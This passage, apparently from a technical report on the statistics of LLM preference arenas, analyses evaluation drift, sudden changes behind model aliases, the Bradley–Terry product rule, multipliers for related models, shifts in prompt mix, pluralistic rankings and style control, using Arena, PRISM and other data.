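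The estimates for open-weight models and dated commercial versions differ by 0.71 points a month, about twice the standard error of the difference if the two estimates are independent. This is a reason to doubt that evaluation drift is the same for every kind of model, which matters for the control method. However, the two groups cover different models and months, and the estimates concern rejections rather than model strengths.

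### Correcting one model with the others

Chen and colleagues also tested whether frozen models can correct for the change. They used the eighteen frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the effect of every calendar month from pairs without that model. They then subtracted those effects from the verdicts on the model's own pairs and measured the remaining trend.

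Before the correction, seventeen of the eighteen models had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. A company that tracked only its own model's rejections would have concluded that the model was getting worse. The correction cut the average trend by 86%, from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall. Chance would produce about one significant trend among eighteen models, so a few models probably had some drift of their own, in how they were judged or served.

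The same correction would do little for ratings from decisive votes, because a shift shared by all the models does not affect those ratings. It is more useful when only some models share a shift. If several frozen models that are good at programming gain together, the analyst can estimate that gain from them and subtract it from the rating of an alias with similar abilities.

### The 2023 fall and the flat average

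The extra rejections replaced decisive votes, whose share fell by 1.62 points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed. The stronger model's share of decisive votes was flat in 2024, with an estimated trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13).

That share fell 9.4 points during 2023 and only partly recovered. From December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below its May level. The linear trend over the whole period is +0.13 points a month and not significant, because a straight line cannot describe a fall followed by a partial recovery.

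Such a fall would be large on the Arena scale. If the stronger model began with 72% of decisive votes, it would lead by 164 points. A drop of 9.4 percentage points would cut the lead to 90, and a recovery to 67% would bring it back to 123. Less careful voting or a change in the prompts could have this effect. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because early votes are sparse, but a fit that uses one scale for the entire log would show strong frozen models declining in 2023 and weak ones improving. The frozen models' innovation variance should therefore have a separate value for 2023.

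Even the flat trend of 2024 does not prove that each model's strength was constant. Three invented frozen models, A, B and C, have ratings of 1,100, 1,000 and 900. Then the prompts change in a way that suits B, whose rating rises to 1,020:

| Pair | Stronger model's share before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 64.0% | 61.3% |
| B against C | 64.0% | 66.6% |
| A against C | 76.0% | 76.0% |
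| Average | 68.0% | 68.0% |

B gained 20 points, but the average share stayed the same to one decimal place because B lost less often to A and won more often against C. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled share can hide such offsetting changes. The control method needs the spread of such movements across models, which an average trend does not provide.

### Opposite movements on Arena in 2025

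Arena's own data contain an example of offsetting changes. In July 2025, LMArena examined how scores, anchored to Mixtral-8x7B, had shifted between its old and new interfaces to learn whether people's preferences had changed. The weights that voters placed on style were fairly stable, so a new taste for long or heavily formatted answers is unlikely to explain the shifts. LMArena identified votes cast after the first in a session as a main contributor.

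These votes lowered the Gemini models' scores and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. A change in the anchor could not move scores in opposite directions. The models need not have changed either, because the scores with and without the later votes come from the same months.

Several of the models whose scores changed were frozen, dated versions. The scores of gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 and o4-mini-2025-04-16 fell notably, while that of claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 rose. But chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias whose underlying model can change, performed almost as well on later votes as on the first ones. An analyst who pooled votes from before and after the new interface could therefore find that the frozen models had drifted more than the alias. The estimated model drift would then be zero or negative, regardless of what OpenAI had done to the alias.

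Using only first votes removes this effect but not the effect of changes in what people ask. LMArena also found more coding prompts and more hard prompts under the new interface, though its switch to a new labelling model may explain part of the increase.

### Evidence that served systems change

The strongest evidence of model drift comes from asking a system the same questions on different dates, with no voters involved. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) did this with five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic. Twice a day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026, each configuration scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents and 15 imagined reforms, for a total of 16,500 judgments.

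The design separates noise from drift in much the same way as a state-space model. Two runs on the same day used an identical prompt, so the difference between them is noise. On the scale from −5 to +5 for presidential actions, this difference averaged between 0.27 and 0.55 points. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because the order of the questions changed daily. As the interval grew from one day to 25 days, the difference rose by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral, where it rose from 0.67 to about 1.0.

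Vasilyev identified three changes in the services during the month:

| Service | Change in the answers | Duration | Sign that a user could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Comments 16% longer, reforms rated as smaller in effect and less contested | Six days | When asked, the model gave a later date for the end of its knowledge |
| Mistral | Comments three to four times as long, milder scores, confidence about one point lower on a five-point scale | From 27 September to the end | A renamed option in the interface |
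| Claude Opus 5 | Scores closer to zero, confidence about half a point lower | Five days | None |

Mistral's change coincided with the account's move to a new version of the service, which the company had announced in its release notes. The causes of the other two changes are unknown. Vasilyev found the unusual Opus days by looking at the data, which makes a false alarm more likely. However, the effect was still significant for 11 of 12 measures when he compared all days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all days after it.

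The noise in Mistral's scores changed along with the scores themselves. The average difference between two runs on the same day fell from 0.66 to 0.46, so a fit with one noise variance for the whole month would set it too low for the first half and too high for the second.

Other researchers have found similar changes over longer periods. Vasilyev cites Cen and colleagues (2025), who queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season. They found both gradual drift and abrupt changes, some of which coincided with known updates. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou had earlier shown that the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved quite differently from the March versions.

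These studies don't measure how many Arena points an alias gains or loses. Vasilyev used consumer apps, where a company can change the tools and standing instructions without changing the endpoint that an arena uses. A chatbot may also become more cautious about politics while its cover letters stay as good as before. But the studies do show that changes under a fixed name are common enough to include in a rating model, and that many are sudden.

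### The Claude Fable 5 votes

Arena itself probably dealt with one such change when it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on its Code, Vision, Document and Search leaderboards to votes from 1 July 2026 onwards. Arena gave no reason, but the date matches a change in how Anthropic served the model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and suspended it for all users three days later, after the US government placed export controls on it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. If the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Arena therefore most likely chose its cut-off because voters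 in June had judged a system with different safeguards. Its announcement does not mention the text leaderboard.

The effect was uneven across benchmarks. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returning model solved 54.8% of the software tasks in APEX-SWE, about 10 percentage points lower than in June. Nearly all the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On APEX-Agents, which tests professional work outside software, it solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 before. The same change could therefore produce a clear break in an arena's coding ratings but none in its writing ratings.

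The fallback also meant that one name covered two models at the same time. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers and published a blended score, while Vals AI published two scores, one that counted the Opus answers and one that treated each refusal as a failure.

A fallback model makes the distinction between model drift and evaluation drift less clear in an arena. Suppose the fallback is 100 points weaker than the main model and answers 10% of prompts. Against an opponent as strong as the main model, the arena entry that combines them wins 48.6% of decisive votes instead of 50%, which lowers its rating by about 10 points. If visitors begin to ask more about security and the fallback answers 20% of prompts, the rating is about 20 points lower. The fallback then writes more of the answers even though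 the provider has changed nothing.

Anthropic changed the safeguards again on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update reduced fallbacks on biology questions by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Arena's changelog lists no second cut-off for this date, so even the restricted scores may combine votes on two configurations. An analyst could treat the model as a new competitor after each known change, or keep it as one competitor and allow its rating to jump on 1 July and 7 August.

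### Telling a sudden break from gradual drift

A single break can look like steady drift if the analyst examines only how differences grow with time. Vasilyev's Mistral data are an example. The service changed once, between the 14th and 15th of the 30 days, yet the average difference between two days kept rising as the interval grew. The reason is that longer intervals are more likely to include the change:

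| Days between two judgments | Pairs of days that include the change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 29 (3%) |
| 5 | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 14 | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| 16 or more | All |

The daily averages, by contrast, show the step at once. Mistral's confidence fell on day 15 and stayed low.

In a state-space fit, the two patterns differ in how the changes are distributed over the months. Two invented aliases each lose 30 points over eleven monthly changes, and the noise in their votes is small enough to ignore. The first has five rises of 4 points, five falls of 4 and one fall of 30. The second has seven falls of 6 points and four rises of 3. For each alias, the analyst compares a random walk with a random walk plus one jump:

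| | Innovation, random walk only | Innovation, with one jump | Change in AIC from adding the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden break | 9.8 points a month | 3.8 | −17 |
| Gradual decline | 5.1 | 4.8 | +2.5 |

Adding the jump lowers the AIC only for the sudden break, so the jump belongs in the first fit and not in the second. The AIC penalizes the jump as two extra parameters, its date and its size. This is somewhat too small a penalty when the analyst has tried every month as the date. Simulated votes from an alias without a break can show how large an improvement to expect by chance.

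Leaving out a real jump also distorts the estimates for the other months. With an innovation of 9.8 points, the fit follows the noise in every month and gives the current rating too wide a margin. The omission also distorts the comparison with the frozen models. Suppose ten aliases have the same monthly innovations as the frozen models, 4 points, except that one alias drops by 30 points once. Over eleven months, the pooled innovation of the aliases rises to 4.9 points, and the method attributes 2.8 points of model drift a month to all ten, although nine of them never changed.

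The frozen models also help to explain a jump. If an alias's rating drops in the same week that the ratings of several frozen models move, a change in the platform or the prompts is the more likely cause, and the analyst can check the dated record of platform changes. If the frozen models' ratings don't move, the provider probably changed the system behind the alias.

Short episodes like those of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are harder to detect. If an alias is 40 points weaker for five days, its rating for that month falls by less than 7 points, which is too small a drop to detect when 1,000 decisive votes give a standard error of 11 points. A weekly rating would fall by 29 points if all five days were in one week, but with 250 votes a week the standard error is 22. Detecting the drop would take roughly 1,000 votes in that week, and the rating would have recovered by the next week.

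## Testing whether one rating per model is enough

Using frozen models to correct for changes in the judging assumes that one number describes each model's strength in a given month. If a model's chance of winning also depends on the opponent, prompt or voter in ways that ratings don't capture, a change in the mix of opponents, prompts or voters can move the ratings of models that have not changed. An analyst should therefore test the assumption before interpreting the drift.

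### What one strength implies

One strength per model fixes the odds between models that have never met. If A beats B in 60% of decisive votes, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If B also beats C in 60%, the odds of A over C must be

1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

so A must win 69% of its votes against C. Bakshi and colleagues call this the product rule. It follows from the Bradley–Terry formula, in which log-odds add along a chain of models.

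The rule fails for two Meta models, Llama 3 70B and the smaller Llama 3 8B. Their results against the same opponents imply that the larger model should win 60.3% of the votes between them, but it won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes. On the Arena scale, the implied gap is 73 points and the direct gap is 105. The direct gap has a standard error of about 4 points, so luck in those votes can't plausibly explain the difference.

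### Comparing direct results with shared opponents

Any analyst with individual votes can repeat this check without fitting a rating model to the whole arena. In an invented example, A and B have both played three other models:

| Opponent | A's share of wins | B's share of wins | Votes for each | Implied lead of A over B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70% | 60% | 500 | 77 points | 28% |
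| D | 55% | 48% | 1,000 | 49 | 63% |
| E | 80% | 75% | 200 | 50 | 9% |

Each implied lead is the difference between the two models' log-odds against that opponent, converted to points. The average lead, weighted by precision, is 57 points with a standard error of 12, so A should win about 58% of its direct votes against B.

Suppose A wins 65% of 400 direct votes, which corresponds to a lead of 108 points with a standard error of 18. The two estimates use different votes, so their difference of 51 points has a standard error of √(12² + 18²), or about 22. If the pair had been chosen in advance, this would be moderately strong evidence against the product rule. In an arena with thousands of pairs, many would show a difference this large by chance.

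Bakshi and colleagues avoid that problem by combining pairs. They plotted direct log-odds against implied log-odds for every pair with at least three shared opponents and fitted a line through the origin. If the product rule holds, the line's slope is 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models, 1.28 for versions of the same model, 1.23 for different sizes and 1.10 for other models from the same company.

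Drift could also break the rule, because a pair's direct votes may come from different weeks than its votes against shared opponents. Using only votes from the same week hardly changed the slopes, which were 1.28, 1.24 and 1.11 for the three kinds of related models and 0.99 for unrelated ones.

### Votes between related models

To measure the effect in a full rating model, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k:

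logit P(A wins) = k × (θ_A − θ_B)

For unrelated models, k is 1. Each kind of related pair gets its own k, estimated together with the strengths. The researchers classified the pairs by public names and documentation before looking at any votes. Without such outside information, a fit could give every pair its own multiplier and match almost any result.

They dropped ties and kept pairs with at least 50 decisive votes, which left 2,650 pairs and 1.14 million votes from the 2024 log. They then repeated the analysis on the 2025 release.

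| Relation | Example | Pairs in the log | Multiplier in the log (95% interval) | Multiplier in the 2025 release | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.24 | 1.35 |
| Sizes of one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| Same company, different generation | Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.17 | 1.12 |

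A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win probability of 55% to 57% and one of 70% to 76%. Votes between two versions are as one-sided as votes between unrelated models with a 37% wider rating gap.

The 2025 release is too small to establish each multiplier separately, but together the three differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.004, or 0.008 after a correction for overdispersion). The results are consistent with those from the log but do not show that the effect was equally large in 2025.

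### Why similar models are easier to tell apart

An old model of choice, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, offers an explanation. Suppose the appeal of each answer is the model's strength plus a random deviation that depends on the prompt and the voter. The voter picks the more appealing answer. If the deviations of two models have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

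σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

A higher correlation between two models' performance makes this noise smaller, so the stronger model wins more of the votes for the same gap in strength. If two versions of a model do badly on the same prompts, those effects cancel out when they are compared. When the models are unrelated, the result depends more on the prompt.

If the deviations of unrelated models are uncorrelated, the three multipliers correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20 among related models. But unrelated models probably share some training data and tendencies, and if so, the true correlations are higher.

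Human ratings from another dataset, PRISM, in which 1,396 people scored two to four answers to the same prompt, support this account. After adjusting for each model's average, the scores of two versions of a model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. By Thurstone's formula, the PRISM correlations imply multipliers of 1.31 for versions, 1.08 for sizes and 1.13 for models from the same company. The multipliers for versions and for models from the same company are close to the Arena estimates, although PRISM contains only two pairs of versions.

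Similar wording also predicts more decisive votes. In the 2025 release, knowing which models belonged to the same family added almost nothing to the prediction once shared vocabulary was taken into account, but in the 2024 data it still helped. In both datasets, similarity of wording or formatting was a better predictor than similarity of meaning.

None of this shows whether the correlation arises within a single vote, because the two answers are alike, or because voters differ. For example, some people may dislike a trait that all of one company's models share. We cannot distinguish these explanations using Arena votes.

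### How well the result holds up

Bakshi and colleagues repeated the fit to the log with different votes and different assumptions:

| Check | Versions | Sizes | Same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties count as half-wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| English prompts only | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Repeated prompts removed | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Prompt mix matched to that of unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
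| Separate strengths for every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each model's first four weeks removed | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

Counting ties as half-wins lowers the multipliers the most, because related models tie more often. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 35% between unrelated models. When voters pick a winner, near-copies are still easier to separate.

Related models often arrive in the same weeks, so the researchers also checked unrelated models that joined within 14 days of each other. The multiplier for these models was 0.99, so launch timing is an unlikely cause.

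The multipliers have little effect on the overall leaderboard. Adding them to the fit changed ratings by an average of 2.2 points and by no more than 8 for any model. Ranks changed by at most three places, and no related pair swapped order. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and these votes largely determine the ratings. The main error is in the predicted result between two related models, which is what a company wants to know when it compares a new version with the old one.

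### When a change in match-ups looks like drift

In a rating model that tracks strengths over time, the effect can also make strengths appear to change when they haven't. Arena often matches a new model heavily against its predecessor after launch. If the new version is 50 points stronger than the old one against unrelated opponents, a multiplier of 1.37 makes its lead in direct votes about 69 points.

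In the launch month, the two versions get 1,000 direct votes against each other, and each gets another 1,000 against well-measured rivals. The direct votes supply two thirds of the information about the gap, so the fit estimates the gap at about 62 points. In a later month with only 100 direct votes, they supply a sixth of the information and the estimate falls to 53. The new version appears to lose 9 points of its lead, although neither model has changed.

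Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that when the Bradley–Terry model does not hold exactly, the fitted strengths are only the best fit to a particular mix of prompts and match-ups. A different sampling policy can produce a different ranking from the same preferences, however many votes the platform collects.

To correct for how often models are paired, they weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform would choose that pair. Arena's reweighting follows the same principle. An analyst comparing months should give each pair the same total weight in every month, even though this adds some noise from pairs with few votes. This weighting does not correct for a change in the prompts.

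### Several rankings behind one number

Voters who disagree can also break the product rule. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) construct two populations that rank six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second has ten equal groups with more varied rankings. In both populations, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in every pair, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models from a to f in both cases.

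In the second population, each person's favourite is one of the top three models, a, b and c. In the first, these are the three models that 40% of people like least, so the leaderboard is a poor guide for them. The totals for each pair don't show this.

The product rule would reveal a problem in either population. If a beats b in 60% of votes and b beats c in 60%, the rule predicts that a beats c in 69%, not 60%. But the analyst needs several votes from the same person to tell which population produced the votes. In the first population, a single vote reveals a person's entire ranking, while in the second it reveals much less. The voter codes in the 2024 log allow a rough version of this test for the few people who voted often.

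Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that such disagreement makes Arena's overall ranking largely uninformative. They studied 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages from the 2025 release, and fitted separate rankings to groups defined by language and task. Their main findings are:

- About 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, because another vote on the same pair went the other way.
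- The overall ranking gave the actual winner a probability of at least 70% in only about a tenth of votes.
- A set of five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking at the same threshold. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner a sufficiently high probability.
- Grok-4, third overall, came last of 52 in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa.

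These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. An ordinary gap of 100 points gives model A a 64% chance of beating model B. Even if that chance were the same for every voter and prompt, 36% of the votes would go to B and cancel another 36% that went to A, for a total of 72%. Similarly, an accurate rating model should rarely give either model a 70% chance of winning when most AI models are less than 147 points apart.

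Another problem with the coverage figure is that a vote counts as covered if *any* of the five rankings predicts it. A ranking with wide gaps and its reverse would together cover every vote, even if the votes were random. The five rankings also came from the same votes they covered. Some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models, so chance alone would put wide gaps between many of their ratings.

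Grok-4's last place may also be largely due to chance. Its listed release date is 9 July 2025 and the data end on 25 July, so it probably had few votes in those languages.

Moondra and colleagues also understate the chance of winning that the overall ranking implies. They convert a 50-point gap into a 53% chance because they use natural logarithms, but the Arena scale uses base 10, which gives 57%.

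There is still good reason to expect real differences between languages. Rankings for languages had wider gaps than those for random groups of votes, and the top five models differed from their overall positions by 5 to 14 places on average across language families. Measuring how much of this is real would require comparing how well each language's own ranking and the overall ranking predict new votes in that language. Moondra and colleagues do not report such a test.

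### When the share of coding prompts rises

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, make the role of prompts explicit. They write a model's strength as a function of the prompt and define its rating as the average over all prompts. With two kinds of prompt, the rating is

rating = share of coding × coding strength + share of writing × writing strength

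The rating can therefore change while both strengths stay the same. In an invented example, A has a strength of 1,560 on coding and 1,480 on writing. B has 1,470 on coding and 1,530 on writing. Both face rivals with a strength of 1,500 on either task, and the share of coding prompts rises by 10 percentage points a month. A Bradley–Terry fit to each month's votes gives:

| Month | Coding prompts | A's rating | B's rating | A's lead |
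|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1,496 | 1,518 | −22 |
| 2 | 30% | 1,504 | 1,512 | −8 |
| 3 | 40% | 1,512 | 1,506 | +6 |
| 4 | 50% | 1,520 | 1,500 | +20 |

A overtakes B in the third month, although each answers every kind of prompt exactly as well as before. A random walk fitted to these ratings would estimate an innovation standard deviation of about 7 points a month. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of this false drift more precise but would not remove the drift.

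The error could be worse if A were a moving alias and B a frozen model. If an analyst held B's strength constant, the fit would have to account for B's losses in some other way, perhaps by raising A's rating further.

The analyst can solve this by estimating two strengths for each model and combining them with fixed shares. At 30% coding, A's rating is 1,504 and B's is 1,512 in all four months. At 50% coding, A leads by 20 points in all four. Each rating is correct for the shares used, so the analyst should publish the shares along with the ratings.

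Splitting the votes by category need not make the overall rating less precise. With 300 coding votes and 700 writing votes against equally strong rivals, the two strength estimates have standard errors of 20 and 13 points. Their average, weighted 30% coding and 70% writing, has a standard error of 11, the same as a single rating from all 1,000 votes. The standard error is larger when the fixed weights differ from the actual vote shares. With 200 coding votes, 800 writing votes and equal weights, it is about 14.

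### Do more complex rating models predict better?

As with drift, the fair way to judge extra terms is by how well they predict new votes. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the assumption that each competitor has one constant strength, using votes from Chatbot Arena and results from seven games. The assumption was rejected in all eight datasets. This could be because one number per competitor is too few or because strengths changed over time.

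They then used several systems to predict each result from the earlier ones. One of them, Elo2k, gives each competitor several numbers instead of one and can represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Another uses the past record of each pair. The table shows each system's log loss.

| System | Chatbot Arena | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.6607 | 0.6898 |
| Glicko | 0.6602 | 0.6893 |
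| Elo2k | 0.6611 | 0.6847 |
| Record of each pair | 0.6619 | 0.6853 |

The complex systems predicted slightly worse than the simple ones on Arena votes, but better on the card game Hearthstone. Tang, Wang and Jin attribute such differences mainly to the amount of data, since complex systems need more games to learn from. But both datasets have about 180 results for each possible pair, so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation here. One rating per competitor may fit Arena's results more closely than Hearthstone's.

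Another alternative estimates how the random deviations of different models are related, without using information about their makers. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* calls this a factored covariance and reports the effect of adding it to a Bradley–Terry fit without ties. The number of parameters rose from 129 to 645, and the typical error on the votes used for fitting halved, from 35.1 to 17.3 wins per pair. On the tenth of the data left out of the fit, the error was 30.0 without the covariance and 30.4 with it, so the extra terms had mostly described noise.

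Bakshi and colleagues compared this covariance model and other flexible alternatives with their own correction, which adds only six parameters. They tested all of them on random votes, on pairs absent from the fitting data and on later votes. The flexible alternatives improved log loss by at most 0.02% overall and did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on the absent pairs. The six-parameter correction improved log loss by about 0.1%, nearly all of it from predicting ties.

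On random held-out votes from the 2024 log, plain ratings put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and the multipliers reduced this error to 4%. When the researchers applied multipliers from the 2024 log to models in the 2025 release, the gain in predicting winners was too small to distinguish from zero. An analyst should therefore re-estimate the multipliers for new models instead of reusing 1.37.

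### What to add to the fit

Categories are the most useful addition for studying drift, because the mix of prompts is known to change. The analyst can write a model's strength in category c and week t as

θ_M,c,t = θ_M,t + u_M,c

where u_M,c is a lasting advantage or weakness on that kind of prompt. For models with few votes in a category, the fit should pull u towards zero. The 2024 log's tags for language, code and difficulty can serve as the categories. A few broad categories are safer than many narrow ones. With 129 models, even 20 topics would add 2,580 values of u.

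Separate category leaderboards also have sparse data. Sargent and colleagues point out that in an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, the first-placed model had a rank spread from 1st to 29th.

Rating models separately by topic does not remove the need for multipliers for related models. When Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate strength for each of 20 topics, the multipliers in the 2025 release rose. An analyst who needs the odds between two versions of a model should include a multiplier or, better, collect direct votes between them. In the researchers' simulations, a new version's predicted share against the old one was typically off by 2.7 percentage points after 3,000 votes against unrelated opponents, compared with 0.9 points after 3,000 direct votes.

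Voter effects are harder to estimate because most voter codes appear only briefly. This rules out estimating a separate strength for every voter-model pair, but the analyst could let regular voters differ in how much they favour long answers, which adds one number per voter. If this doesn't improve predictions of their later votes, the analyst should leave it out.

Each addition should improve predictions for the votes it is meant to explain. An average over all votes can hide a useful correction for related models, since votes on these models make up only about a tenth of the log.

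When the data cannot support any of these terms, the analyst can still publish a single rating for each model, but only as a summary of how often it won with the prompts, voters and opponents of that period. A change in the rating may then have come from a change in the prompts alone.

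## Judging whether a ranking gap is a capability gap

After correcting for noise, drift and the mix of prompts, an analyst has a list of strengths with margins of error. The votes behind it show how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. Judging whether the preferred model is also more capable takes evidence from outside the arena.

### What a gap means in votes

The *probability of superiority* is the probability, given the votes, that model A is truly stronger than model B. Suppose A leads B by 7 points and each score has a standard error of 5. If the errors are independent, the lead has a standard error of 7.1 points, so it is 0.99 standard errors above zero. On a normal curve, that gives an 84% probability that A is stronger. With full Bayesian sampling, the analyst can instead calculate the share of draws in which A is ahead.

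The *expected vote share* is the share of decisive votes that A should win against B. For a 7-point lead it is 51%. Readers can easily confuse the two figures, so it is best to publish both:

| A's lead | Standard error of the lead | Probability that A is stronger | A's expected vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.5 | over 99.9% | 50.3% |
| 7 | 7.1 | 84% | 51.0% |
| 40 | 35 | 87% | 55.7% |
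| 100 | 7.1 | over 99.9% | 64.0% |

In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, and visitors compared the results with each other and with NVIDIA's own version. In the second round of voting, the assistant trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led NVIDIA's by 7 points after an adjustment for style, but was ahead in only 58% of bootstrap resamples. These figures imply a standard error of about 35 points, which is large because the round had only 1,096 votes for eleven models. Without the adjustment, NVIDIA's version led the runner-up by 81 points and was ahead in 99.5% of resamples.

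Some arenas publish a single percentage for each competitor. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two browser games that coding agents made and vote for the better one. The arena reports each agent's expected win rate, which is the mean of its Bradley–Terry win probabilities against all the other agents. This is easier to read than a rating of 1,527, but it depends on which other agents are in the table. An agent rated 1,500 has an expected win rate of 63% against two rivals rated 1,500 and 1,300. If the platform removes the weaker rival, the figure drops to 50%.

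### How much of the spread is real

An analyst can also estimate what share of the variance in a group's ratings comes from stable differences between the models:

share = (observed variance − noise variance) / observed variance

Suppose every score again has a standard error of 5 points, so the noise variance is 25. Across a whole leaderboard whose scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, stable differences explain

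(10,000 − 25) / 10,000 = 99.75%

of the variance. Among top models whose scores have a standard deviation of 6, they explain

(36 − 25) / 36 = 31%

The votes are equally precise in both cases. A claim that "99% of the differences on the leaderboard are real" is therefore meaningless without the set of models it covers, and it provides very little evidence about which model is first.

The share also predicts how much of a lead will remain in new votes. If A and B belong to the group with a spread of 6, the best guess is that 31% of A's 7-point lead, or about 2 points, is real. The probability that A is stronger falls from 84% to 71% because the earlier calculation didn't include how close the models in this group are.

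Drift further reduces the share of variance explained by stable differences. If the models' strengths have drifted independently since the start of the period, with a standard deviation of 2 points, drift accounts for another 4 of the 36 units of variance. That leaves 7/36, or 19%, for stable differences.

Adding one or two models can change the result. On Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, the scores of the models ranked third to fifteenth had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. Including the top two raises it to 9.6. With an assumed standard error of 5 points, the formula gives 32% for the thirteen models and 73% for all fifteen.

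These two percentages only illustrate the formula, because the real standard errors differ between models and many are smaller than 5. The formula also assumes that nobody picked the group by its scores. Luck helps put a model in the top fifteen, so errors and strengths are no longer independent within that group. It is safer to define the group in advance, for example as the newest flagship model from each large developer.

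### Leads that are certain but tiny, or large but a matter of taste

Measuring a 2-point lead of model A over model B with a standard error of 0.5 would take about 480,000 direct votes. The lead would then be almost certain, but A would win only about 503 of every 1,000 decisive votes. A small difference in price or speed would matter more to most buyers.

Even a clear lead may not justify a model's higher cost. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon was 46 points above Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, so it should win about 57% of decisive votes between them. Arena listed the median cost per task as $0.05 for Carbon and $0.01 for MiMo.

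A large lead can also last for months without reflecting any difference in capability. In an invented example, two companies serve the same model, but one adds headings and bold text to its answers. If that version wins 60% of decisive votes every month, it holds a steady 70-point lead. In a state-space fit, estimated drift would be zero and the whole gap would appear as a stable difference in strength. That result is correct in the sense that people reliably prefer the formatted answers. In a real case, Meta tuned a customised version of Llama 4 Maverick for voters' preferences.

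### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a way to estimate and remove part of this effect. It adds four differences between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry fit: their length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the feature is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens give a value of 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescaled each feature to make the coefficients comparable, and estimated the coefficients together with the models' strengths. The last column converts each coefficient to Arena points for a one-standard-deviation difference in the feature.

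| Feature | Coefficient | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 |

Length has by far the largest coefficient, but these features tend to occur together, so each coefficient depends on which other features are in the fit. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

With all four features in the fit, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th place to 10th, while Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first. The size of a coefficient does not show which feature matters most for a particular model. Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, compared with two for length alone.

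Style control has been Arena's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. Arena has also tested a version that adjusts for emoji and tone, using an AI model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones. Adjusting for tone and emoji lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and the customised Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rank.

The choice of features to adjust for can greatly change a ranking. *What Wins a Vote?* adjusted the French Compar:IA votes for formatting, length and several properties of the language, and 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. On that arena's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

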